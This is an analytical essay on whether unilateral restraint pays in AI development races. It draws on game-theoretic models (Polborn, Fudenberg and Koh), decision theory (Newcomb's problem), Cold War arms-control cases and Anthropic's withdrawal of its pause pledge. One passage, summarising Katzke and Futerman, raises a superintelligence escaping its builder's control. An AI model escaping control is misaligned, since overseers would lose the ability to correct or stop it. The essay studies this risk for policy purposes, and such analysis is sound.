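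Polborn also finds that two developers are the most dangerous number, provided that no developer values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. With more competitors, a slightly stronger system is less likely to win, so each developer gains less from loosening its restrictions a little and has less reason to do so. This differs from the earlier example with several racing parties, where the private gain was fixed and adding rivals weakened the case for restraint.

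His formula understates the risk for larger groups because it is based only on small changes. With ten developers and a moderate advantage from strength, it gives a risk of about 2.6 per cent. At that level, a developer could do better by making its system twice as loose, if the technology allows it. Large changes stop being worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 3.4 per cent. That is still about half the risk with two developers, so Polborn's comparison holds in this example.

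### Arguments against racing without a formal model

Katja Grace's comparison of building AI to eating sand is a good reply to the claim that everyone must want to build whatever they can. But eating sand harms only the person who eats it, whereas a rival's AI can harm a country that builds none. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much safer a country becomes by holding back when another is already building.

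Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make: that the first state to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that if both hold, a race would be extremely dangerous for three reasons. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its builder if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the United States.

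They add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew very quickly, which is also when losing control is most likely. This is a good objection to treating the prize and the risk as independent. Someone who argues for racing by raising the estimate of *W* should probably raise the estimate of *q* too.

One-sided restraint would affect the three dangers differently. A state that builds nothing gives its rival no project to attack, although it may be tempted to attack the rival's. It also avoids concentrating power in the leaders of a project of its own, whatever the rival does. This benefit lowers the private gain from racing even if restraint doesn't prevent a shared catastrophe. But restraint reduces the risk that the rival loses control of its system only if the rival responds by slowing down or taking more care. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that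 restraint is best against a rival certain to race. They propose verification, so that no state has to race for fear that others are racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race would dominate the loser. If not, the prize is smaller. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, for equal states with *σ* at 0.1, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which restraint becomes dominant from 8.9 to about 5.9. In Tan's model and the forum post's, the rival's system creates the full danger whether or not we race. A smaller prize then gives less reason to join a racing rival, but it can't make restraint the better reply as long as winning brings any private gain after the costs of racing.

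## What if the rival's choice depends on one's own?

Restraint can be the wrong choice even if it is best against each choice the rival could make. That comparison treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a rival that sees what we do may respond to it. With independent dangers of 10 per cent, each state gets 0 if both hold back, −6 if it races alone, −16 if it holds back alone and −19 if both race, so restraint is strategically dominant. But suppose the rival races if we hold back and holds back if we race. We then get −16 by holding back and −6 by racing, so we should race.

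Restraint can also be the better choice when racing is dominant, if the rival responds to what we do. With independent dangers of 2 per cent each, mutual restraint is worth 0 to us, racing alone 2, restraining alone −8 and mutual racing −3.96, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival copies whatever we do, restraint gives us 0 and racing gives us −3.96.

In both cases our choice affects which column we are in, so the columns fail the test of act-independence. This can matter even when the rival's response is uncertain. In the game with 10 per cent dangers, if our racing is sure to stop the rival, then racing is better when the rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to race if we hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, if our racing is sure to make the rival race, then restraint is better when the rival is more than about 50.5 per cent likely to hold back if we do.

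### Actions, plans and commitment

A rival that moves second can choose a plan, which specifies a reply to each thing we might do. With two options on each side, it has four plans. These are our payoffs against each of them:

| Rival's plan | Hold back (10% dangers) | Race (10% dangers) | Hold back (2% dangers) | Race (2% dangers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 0 | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| Always race | −16 | −19 | −8 | −3.96 |
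| Copy us | 0 | −19 | 0 | −3.96 |
| Do the opposite | −16 | −6 | −8 | 2 |

When the columns are the rival's plans, neither option dominates in either game. With 10 per cent dangers, restraint is better against every plan except doing the opposite of one's own choice. With 2 per cent dangers, racing is better unless the rival plans to copy one's choice.

If the two projects are equally dangerous, a worse catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for restraint against a rival that does the opposite of what we do. Exactly one side races whatever we choose, so the risk is the same either way. Our choice only decides which side gains 4 and which loses 6. Restraint can be best against all four of the rival's plans only if our project is more dangerous than the rival's. If the catastrophe means a loss of 100, our project would have to carry over 10 percentage points more risk.

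We can disregard a plan that the rival would have no reason to carry out. If the rival has the same payoffs as we do and the dangers are 10 per cent, it does best to hold back whatever it sees us do. A threat to do the opposite of what we do would be empty, so we can safely hold back. But if the rival valued a lone lead at 12 instead of 4, it really would do the opposite. If we held back, it would race, because racing alone would be worth 2 to it and holding back would be worth 0. If we raced, it would hold back, because holding back would be worth −16 to it and racing would be worth −19.

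If both sides choose at the same time, that rival can work out that restraint is dominant for us, so it races and we get −16. We do better if we can commit, which means choosing first, in a way that the rival can see and we can't undo. If we commit to racing, we get −6, so racing is the better option to commit to, even though it is worse for us than restraint against each of the rival's actions.

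Commitment can favour restraint in the same way. In the game with 2 per cent dangers, suppose the catastrophe would cost the rival 250 but us still 100. The rival then prefers to match our choice. If both sides choose at once, the rival expects us to race, because racing is our dominant strategy, so it races too. If we commit to restraint first, it holds back too, and we get 0 instead of −3.96. The commitment has to bind us, because we would gain 2 by racing once the rival had held back. Dismantling a production line binds a government more than announcing a pause does.

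In an assurance game, moving first may be enough to secure restraint on both sides. If a single racer is enough to create the full 10 per cent danger, a state that visibly holds back gives its rival a reason to do the same, and then has no reason to start racing itself. In chicken, moving first favours racing. If there is danger only when both sides race, the first to start gets a payoff of 4, because its rival would rather accept −6 than race too and get −10.

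### Fear of being attacked first

A rival may also respond to what it expects us to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational sides could frighten each other into a war. Each might attack only to avoid being attacked, and each knows that the other might do the same. He considered whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear increased the other's.

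Two rivals' fears don't always feed each other until they attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a state loses nothing if there is peace, 30 if it attacks first, 100 if it suffers a surprise attack, and 60 if both sides attack at once. It should then attack only if it thinks the other is more than 43 per cent likely to. If each side sees a 10 per cent chance that a fanatic leads the other, and any other leader has these payoffs, both sides wait, because each knows that the other is worried but not worried enough to attack.

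The outcome is different if leaders vary in how much danger they will tolerate. Suppose each side gives these probabilities to the kind of leader it faces:

| Leader attacks if the perceived risk of attack is at least | Probability of such a leader | Total chance of attack if all leaders up to this row attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 15% | 35% |
| 35% | 15% | 50% |
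| 60% | 50% | 100% |

The 10 per cent chance of a fanatic is enough to make the next kind of leader attack, which raises the risk to 20 per cent. That makes the next kind attack too, and so on until the risk reaches 50 per cent. If the leaders in the second row tolerated a risk of up to 15 per cent, the risk would never rise above 10 per cent.

Restraint can interrupt this process if it takes away the means of a surprise attack, since the other side then has less to fear. But cutting a missile force too far can invite an attack, as in Intriligator and Brito's model. Schelling (1980) warns in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual answer about how many missiles a treaty should allow. Schelling (2005) argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that military cooperation with a potential enemy can improve a country's own military position.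 On this view, a country can restrain itself for military reasons without renouncing its defence.

The security dilemma, which Jervis analysed in a 1978 article, is a related problem. When a state arms to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and their response may leave it no safer than before. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defending is easier and defensive weapons are recognisable, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

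People who disagree about restraint often disagree about why the rival is arming. In the spiral model in international relations, the rival arms out of fear, so our restraint calms it. In the deterrence model it arms out of ambition, and is tempted by our restraint but stopped by our strength. In the simplest case, a frightened rival copies us and an ambitious one does the opposite, so we have to estimate which kind we face. With 10 per cent dangers, we should hold back if the rival is more than about 34 per cent likely to be frightened. With 2 per cent dangers, that figure rises to about 72 per cent.

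### When a laggard cuts corners

A rival's response may also depend on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that each have one of three levels of knowledge about a risky technology and may advance to the next level by chance. A state that doesn't wait can use the most powerful version it understands, or a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely. At the highest level, a state can win without any danger. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing to the rival lowers a side's payoff by less than 1. The size of this second loss measures what the paper calls enmity.

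A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why both enmity and capability matter. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while a hasty attempt has a 40 per cent chance of victory, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case it still loses. Count victory as 0 and disaster as −1. If the laggard is hostile enough to consider losing 60 per cent as bad as disaster, waiting is worth −0.6 and the attempt −0.4, so it makes the attempt. If it considers losing only 15 per cent as bad, waiting is worth −0.15 and the attempt −0.175, so it waits. The hostile laggard also waits if its technology is poor enough. With a 2 per cent chance of victory and the same chance of disaster, its attempt is worth about −0.63, compared with −0.6 for waiting.

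In the full model, waiting is more attractive to the laggard because it may catch up. When enmity is high and the laggard's crude technology works fairly well, the total risk of disaster falls once the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better. When enmity is low or the crude technology is ineffective, catching up increases the risk, because the laggard had been holding back. A leader that slows down and lets its rival catch up could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous.

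The leader's restraint depends on what it expects to happen if the laggard catches up. In one example, losing is 30 per cent as bad as disaster. If the most powerful available version carries a risk between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits but the leader uses a safer version. Above about 20 per cent, the leader waits too, although the safer version is no more dangerous than before. It now expects both sides to be careful if the laggard catches up, so it has less to lose by letting that happen.

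Safety research can therefore backfire. If it cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent, both states switch from waiting to using that version at every stage. Leaders in the paper's model also sometimes take more risk to finish before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. These results describe the safest equilibrium, so real rivals could do worse.

### Pacing the frontier

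In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. That month, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In the model, each of two firms can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, *g*, slower than racing.

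Disaster can strike only when the frontier is above the safety threshold. Both firms then face a hazard rate, the rate at which disaster strikes firms that have survived so far. This rate depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, so a firm that has gone too far remains dangerous while it pauses.

Suppose a racing firm's own progress raises its profits by 10 per cent a year (*α*), a racing rival lowers them by 5 per cent a year (*β*), and the firm discounts future profits at 15 per cent a year (*r*). Suppose also that safety advances at half the speed of racing. These figures keep the proportions of one of the paper's examples. If both firms advance only as fast as safety, which the paper calls pacing, their profits grow by 2.5 per cent a year without danger. If both race, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year until a disaster happens.

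Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles, or sets of plans for the two firms. In the racing profile, both firms race in every position. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a leader may race for a while before it slows down and lets the rival draw level. Tied firms pace along the safety threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race.

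The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to the firms. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | With the figures above | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 2.5% a year | Racing, with no lasting pacing by tied firms at the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2.5% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
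| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not the racing profile |

The lower cutoff is 2.5 per cent, the growth that both firms give up by pacing together (5 per cent minus 2.5). If the hazard is lower than that, both prefer racing. The upper cutoff is 5 per cent, the growth that a leader gives up by pacing while its rival races. Pacing halves the 10 per cent that the leader gains from its own progress but doesn't change the 5 per cent that it loses to the rival.

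To find out how much the rival's response matters, suppose instead that two tied firms at the safety threshold must each choose once and for all between pacing and racing. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the paper's formulas give these payoffs, in years of a firm's initial profit:

| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
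| 1.5% | 8.0 | 11.1 | 6.1 | 8.7 | No dilemma: both prefer racing |
| 4.5% | 8.0 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6% | 8.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 6.3 | Assurance game |

Restraint isn't dominant at any of these hazards. The danger depends only on the firm that is ahead, so a tied firm that slows down while its rival races loses profit without making anyone safer. At 4.5 per cent, a firm would also gain by breaking away from a rival that kept pacing, getting 8.3 instead of 8.0. But in the pacing profile, the rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind, so the firm that breaks away gets only 6.9 and would do better to keep pacing.

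Unlike a tied firm, a leader can gain by slowing down even if its rival will race whatever happens. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and two years of racing ahead. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival needs four years to catch up, and there is no danger during that time. With a hazard of 4.5 per cent, pacing for those four years and then racing is worth 6.79 years of the leader's initial profit, compared with 6.90 from racing at once. With a hazard of 6 per cent, it is worth 6.44, compared with 6.25. Slowing down is therefore better above the upper cutoff, but only until the rival draws level.

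Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If safety advances at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2 per cent. Firms can then sustain pacing at a hazard of 1.5 per cent, which was too low before. However, firms that have already raced far past the safety threshold may not stop. In the original example with a hazard of 4.5 per cent, two tied firms pause only if they have been racing beyond the threshold for less than about two and a half years. After that, they would lose more than they gained by waiting for safety to catch up.

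### What a firm can secure by pausing alone

A firm tied with its rival can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing. The rival then can't get ahead, so it can't raise the hazard above the level of a joint race or reduce the firm's profits any faster than a joint race would. Pausing doesn't guarantee this, because the rival may keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh do find a payoff that a firm can secure by pausing, but only by assuming that the rival acts in its own interest. They consider subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's plan is best for it whatever has happened so far. Suppose one firm pauses for a while. However far the rival gets in the meantime, the rival can then bring the frontier back to the safety threshold, pace for a time and race later. The rival's equilibrium plan must be worth at least as much to it as this cautious one.

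That protects the firm that paused, because the two firms survive or fail together. A rival can expect high profits only if disaster is unlikely for some time. The speed limits also prevent one firm's profits from growing, or the other's from shrinking, too quickly. If the two firms' current profits are equal, the one that paused therefore gets at least (*r* − *α*)/(*r* + *β*) times its rival's payoff. Each firm can then count on a better payoff when they next meet at the safety threshold, and the same argument gives a better guarantee at earlier meetings. Repeating the argument produces guarantees that approach a limit. The proof requires *r* to be greater than *α* and safety to advance at more than half of racing speed.

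How much the guarantee adds depends heavily on the growth rates. Suppose safety advances at 80 per cent of racing speed, *α* is 3 per cent, *β* is 1 per cent, *r* is still 15 per cent, and the hazard rate is 20 per cent a year. A firm can secure about 3.0 years of initial profit by racing and, under the formulas for pausing, about 3.4. Pacing together would be worth about 7.5. With the earlier growth rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the fraction is only a quarter, and the argument adds nothing to what racing secures, even at a hazard rate of 100 per cent a year.

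The proof of this guarantee relies on the rival taking a cautious path, so it does not show that restraint is best whatever the rival does. A rival may not take that path if it underestimates the hazard or cares more about winning than about its future profits.

### Hidden capabilities

A firm can only respond to progress that it knows about. In another version of the model, a new system stays secret for a fixed time before its developer deploys it, and only deployed systems earn profits or create danger. A firm that breaks away has that long to build a lead before its rival starts racing. These are the longest delays at which pacing can last, using the original growth rates and a constant hazard:

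| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | About 4 months |
| 3% a year | About 21 months |
| 4.5% a year | About 12 years |
| 5% a year or more | No limit |

At 5 per cent or more, a firm wouldn't gain by racing even if the rival never found out and kept pacing. Below that, the firm has reason to hold back only if the rival might respond, and the longer the response would take, the weaker that reason is.

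Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before deployment. That would make pacing possible at more levels of risk but wouldn't guarantee it, because in this version of the model, both firms racing when tied is still an equilibrium at every level of hazard. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Pacing should be easier to sustain than the model implies if a firm that slows down moves its researchers to safety, but harder if safety researchers need the latest systems to make progress.

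### Rivals who reason alike

Two rivals' choices can also match without either affecting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who are isolated from each other but know that they think alike. One twin's decision to cooperate is good evidence that the other has decided the same, but does not cause it.

Suppose two states with 2 per cent dangers are this similar, so that each is 95 per cent likely to match the other's choice. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the rival's choice given our own, which makes restraint worth −0.4 and racing about −3.7, so on this theory we should hold back. Restraint is better whenever the chance of a match is above about 72 per cent. The threshold was the same for a rival that might be frightened or ambitious, because the arithmetic is the same. But our restraint would cause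 a frightened rival to hold back, whereas a twin would have made the same choice anyway.

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of our choice matter. We can't influence the twin, so the probability that it holds back is the same whether we race or not. Whatever that probability is, racing is better by between 2 and 4.04, so on this theory we should race. The dominance argument therefore holds under causal decision theory but not under evidential decision theory.

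*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to the best-known version of this conflict. A being that is very good at predicting people's choices has prepared two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000. An opaque one contains $1 million if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The being has already made its prediction, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than leaving the transparent one. But if the being is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take only the opaque box receive $900,000 on average, while people who take both receive $101,000.

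Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about Newcomb's problem objected that the dominance argument wrongly assumes the box's contents are probabilistically independent of the choice. Causal theorists reply that causal independence is enough. According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

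The two theories agree about near-copies when restraint is dominant. With 10 per cent dangers, restraint is better whatever the twin chooses, and expecting the twin to make the same choice strengthens the case for it. Similarity can also matter to a causal theorist in an assurance game. If a single racer creates the full danger, a state should hold back when it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will. A state that notices it is inclined towards restraint, and knows that its rival thinks the same way, has a reason to be more confident that the rival will hold back, even if its own choice doesn't influence the rival.

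### Challenges to causal dominance

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, agree that you should take both boxes, but they reject the usual reason, a principle they call Causal Dominance. It forbids an option if another is better in every state that the chooser can't influence. In their counterexample, a predictor puts $100 in either a white or a black box, trying to pick the one you won't open. You press a button to open one of the boxes. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about people who press with their right hand, but only half the time about people who press with their left. Pressing with your right hand earns you an extra $5.

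Whichever button you press and wherever the money is, you get $5 more by using your right hand, so using your right hand causally dominates using your left. But people who use their right hand get $15 on average, while those who use their left get $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand.

A defender of causal dominance might answer that people also earn more by choosing a dominated option in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells point out a difference. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually have $1 million available to them, while people who take both usually have very little. The one-boxers end up richer for that reason, not because they chose better. With the buttons, $105 is always available, so left-handers can't be earning more because they had more money available.

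They explain the difference by asking whether a principle can guide the person choosing. Someone who takes both boxes can know what they will do and still think it the best choice. But someone about to press the white button with their right hand has reason to think that the money is in the black box. As soon as they settle on an option, they have evidence that the other button would be better.

This objection weakens the argument for restraint less than it might seem. In the button case, neither right-handed option dominates every alternative, because either button might be the better one. Spencer and Wells find no counterexample in which a chooser who knows their own mind and reasons perfectly has one option that causally dominates all the others. If restraint and racing are the only options and one dominates the other, then it dominates every alternative. The objection could matter if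 a state had further options, such as racing openly or in secret, and faced a rival that was good at predicting some of them.

They do have a counterexample for people who can't work everything out. A firefighter must choose a door at once and has no time to calculate that one of them is dominant, so it is rational for her to choose a door she knows is fairly good. A government that can't tell in time whether restraint is dominant is in a similar position.

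Other recent work supports the causal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Bacon's (2022) argument that only this theory maximises the expectation of an option's actual value, and Nielsen's (2024) argument that only it respects the value of information. Neither argument would persuade someone who thinks a good choice should be good news about what the rival will do.

The encyclopedia also describes a partial reconciliation between the two theories. Before the prediction, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to become the kind of person who takes one box, since the predictor will respond to that disposition. The same reasoning applies to a state whose rival studies its decision-making before acting. If the state can change its laws or institutions so that it reliably holds back when its rival does, and the rival can see this, the change influences the rival's choice and both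 theories can recommend it. If the rival has already made an irreversible choice, the change comes too late to influence that choice.

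## What has happened when one side held back?

When one side holds back, its rival may carry on as before, increase its own efforts to compensate, or hold back too. The models of technology races assume one of these responses, but governments have sometimes tried to limit their own work on dangerous weapons, and historians know a good deal about how their rivals responded.

### The nuclear test moratorium

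Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The fallout crossed borders and also came down on the countries that did the testing. A 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. This harm was shared, but it was much smaller than that of a nuclear war.

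At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests. It had just finished a series, so it gave up little at first by halting. The United States and Britain went on testing through the summer, but the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. President Eisenhower had been attracted to a moratorium since 1954, when he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In August 1958 an international conference of scientists reported that a network of control posts could detect most tests. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three ran some last-minute tests that autumn and then stopped.

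Restraint had opponents in both governments. Time reported in 1959 that Eisenhower had extended the halt by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to continue research on compact weapons with less fallout. Khrushchev's military was also pressing him to resume testing. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Meanwhile, the negotiators could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was.

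Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, he said the Western powers had forced him to by threatening war over his proposals for Germany. The United States tested underground two weeks later. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes Kennedy's complaint that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". Both leaders had been under pressure at home to test again before the other side gave them a public reason, so neither statement fully explains the return to testing.

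The moratorium may have postponed much of the testing rather than prevented it. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons between them in 1961 and 1962. That averages at least 50 tests a year over the four years from 1959, compared with about 39 a year from 1953 to 1958. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests. Testing had also been rising steeply before the halt, so there might have been even more tests without it.

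The more lasting benefit came from the negotiations that began with the moratorium. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and it ended atmospheric testing by the countries that signed. They then routinely tested underground, and Burr and Montford think the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to go on developing weapons. The treaty reduced the danger from fallout, but it's hard to argue that it also reduced the danger of nuclear war.

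For almost three years neither superpower tested nuclear weapons, and when one resumed, the other followed within two weeks. Each seemed to copy what the other did. This is better evidence for offering to stop if the other side does than for stopping alone. When the Soviet Union stopped alone in the spring of 1958, the United States kept testing until the end of October, and by then the Soviet Union had resumed.

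### Biological weapons

President Nixon asked for nothing in return when he renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and limited American research to defence. He added toxins to the ban a few months later, and the army destroyed its stocks.

The United States probably gave up little that it wanted to keep. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, finds it plausible that American planners feared biological weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb" for hostile countries that could not afford nuclear ones. On that account, the planners had learned from secret trials how many people biological weapons could kill, and the renunciation was meant to persuade other countries that such weapons were not worth having. A state with a large nuclear arsenal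 benefits when no other country has a cheap substitute, so continuing the program may even have harmed the United States' own interests. Nixon was also facing criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992, under President Yeltsin.

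The motives for the Soviet programme are less certain, because much of the evidence comes from interviews with former participants. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes scientists who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses and that the country was falling behind. The Soviets also suspected the United States, and American agencies had encouraged that suspicion. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, described how the agencies had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme.

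If Soviet leaders believed those reports, they were not responding to American restraint, because they didn't know of any. The Soviet Union had also had a biological programme since the 1920s and might have enlarged it whatever Nixon did. So the case shows that a rival may continue its programme and cheat on a treaty that nobody can check, but not that the Soviet Union expanded its programme because the United States had stopped.

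The total danger probably still rose. The agents in the American arsenal did not spread easily from person to person, while the Soviet programme worked on plague and smallpox, which do. The United States therefore gave up the programme that was less likely to cause a pandemic. However, keeping it would not have made the Soviet programme safer, and would have given Moscow a better excuse for its own work.

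### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy thousands of nuclear weapons, and he invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) lists the American cuts. The United States removed about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with another 400 at home. It took nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and destroyed about half of its naval tactical stockpile. A case study with the same title (Koch 2012) recounts that by the end of the day after the announcement, no American strategic bombers were on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

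Bush was prepared to do nearly all of this alone. Several military leaders thought that advanced conventional weapons could now do many of the same jobs, and the Senate had already voted against funding three of the missile programmes he cancelled.

Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October, and according to Koch his answer went further than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted. He promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to take naval tactical weapons off ships. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*, by one of Gorbachev's advisers, includes the paper that Gorbachev handed to Bush later that month. The paper lists 503 intercontinental missiles, with 1,154 warheads, to come off alert, and sets deadlines between 1995 and 2000 for destroying the tactical weapons. In it, the Soviet side also claims that its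 effort surpassed the American one. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) also reports that some of the Soviet cuts went further than the American ones.

Some of Gorbachev's concessions were less generous than they looked, because the Soviet Union had already planned to retire the submarines he mentioned and did not routinely keep its bombers on alert.

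The Soviet Union also had strong reasons to cut. After the attempted coup in August, both governments feared losing track of small, portable warheads as the country broke apart. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, mention that an opposition movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize nuclear weapons. They add that Gorbachev needed to save money and wanted to raise his standing with Bush. According to a World History Commons summary, CIA analysts also thought he was trying to re-establish himself as a leader in American eyes.

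The collapse of Soviet power had therefore reduced both sides' private gain from keeping these weapons. The Soviet cuts might have come without Bush's announcement, though probably later and in a less orderly way. Koch suggests that American restraint helped by making the other Soviet republics more willing to send warheads to Russia. They would have been reluctant if they thought the warheads would simply join the Russian arsenal, but they had less reason to object if Russia was going to destroy them as part of an exchange with the United States.

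Neither country could check what the other did. CIA analysts calculated in November 1991 that the pledges would eliminate almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but according to the Center for History and New Media they doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out. It also turned out that by "central storage" the Americans meant sites far from operational bases, while the Russians meant any store controlled by one department of the defence ministry, even at a naval base. In 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound.

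Most of the cuts happened anyway. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991 and calculate that about 5,000 were left by the early 2000s. They think Russia finished two or three years after saying it was no longer bound. They put the total reduction by both countries at 25,000 or more, while NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn. The whole American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. Both countries kept more than enough to deter an attack, so the cuts reduced the risk of theft and accident without making a first strike tempting. The total danger fell more clearly in this case than in the other two Cold War cases.

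Gorbachev's reply also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Bush received coolly. The United States eventually stopped testing too, but only after Congress overruled Bush and voted for a moratorium. Its last test was in September 1992, a year after Gorbachev's reply.

These three cases can't reliably show how often rivals carry on when the other side holds back. If we count the biological programme as the one case where the rival carried on, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1 to 91 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. They are not a random sample, because they are all famous and involve the same two superpowers, and a government that quietly held back and got no answer would probably not have attracted a case study. The cases do suggest things to check in a new one, including whether the rival can see the restraint, whether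 it believes what it sees, and whether it already wanted to stop.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to show restraint whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

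Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that he didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

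Anthropic (2026) described three other difficulties in a separate announcement. First, it had hoped that clear evidence of a dangerous capability would persuade governments and competitors to act, but tests often left it unsure whether a model had such a capability. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this is not enough to show that the risk is high. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone, and it cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

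In its argument about the least careful companies, Anthropic claims that its own presence makes its rivals' work less dangerous, so its marginal risk is negative. This is a stronger claim than that rivals would carry on during a pause, because if they merely carried on, pausing would still remove whatever danger Anthropic was adding. The stronger claim may be true, but Anthropic has little evidence for it, and concedes in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a company that pauses loses customers to those that don't.

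Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done the same. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost. Some competitors built similar filters. But a rival that copies a framework or a filter may not copy a pause, because a pause would cost it far more.

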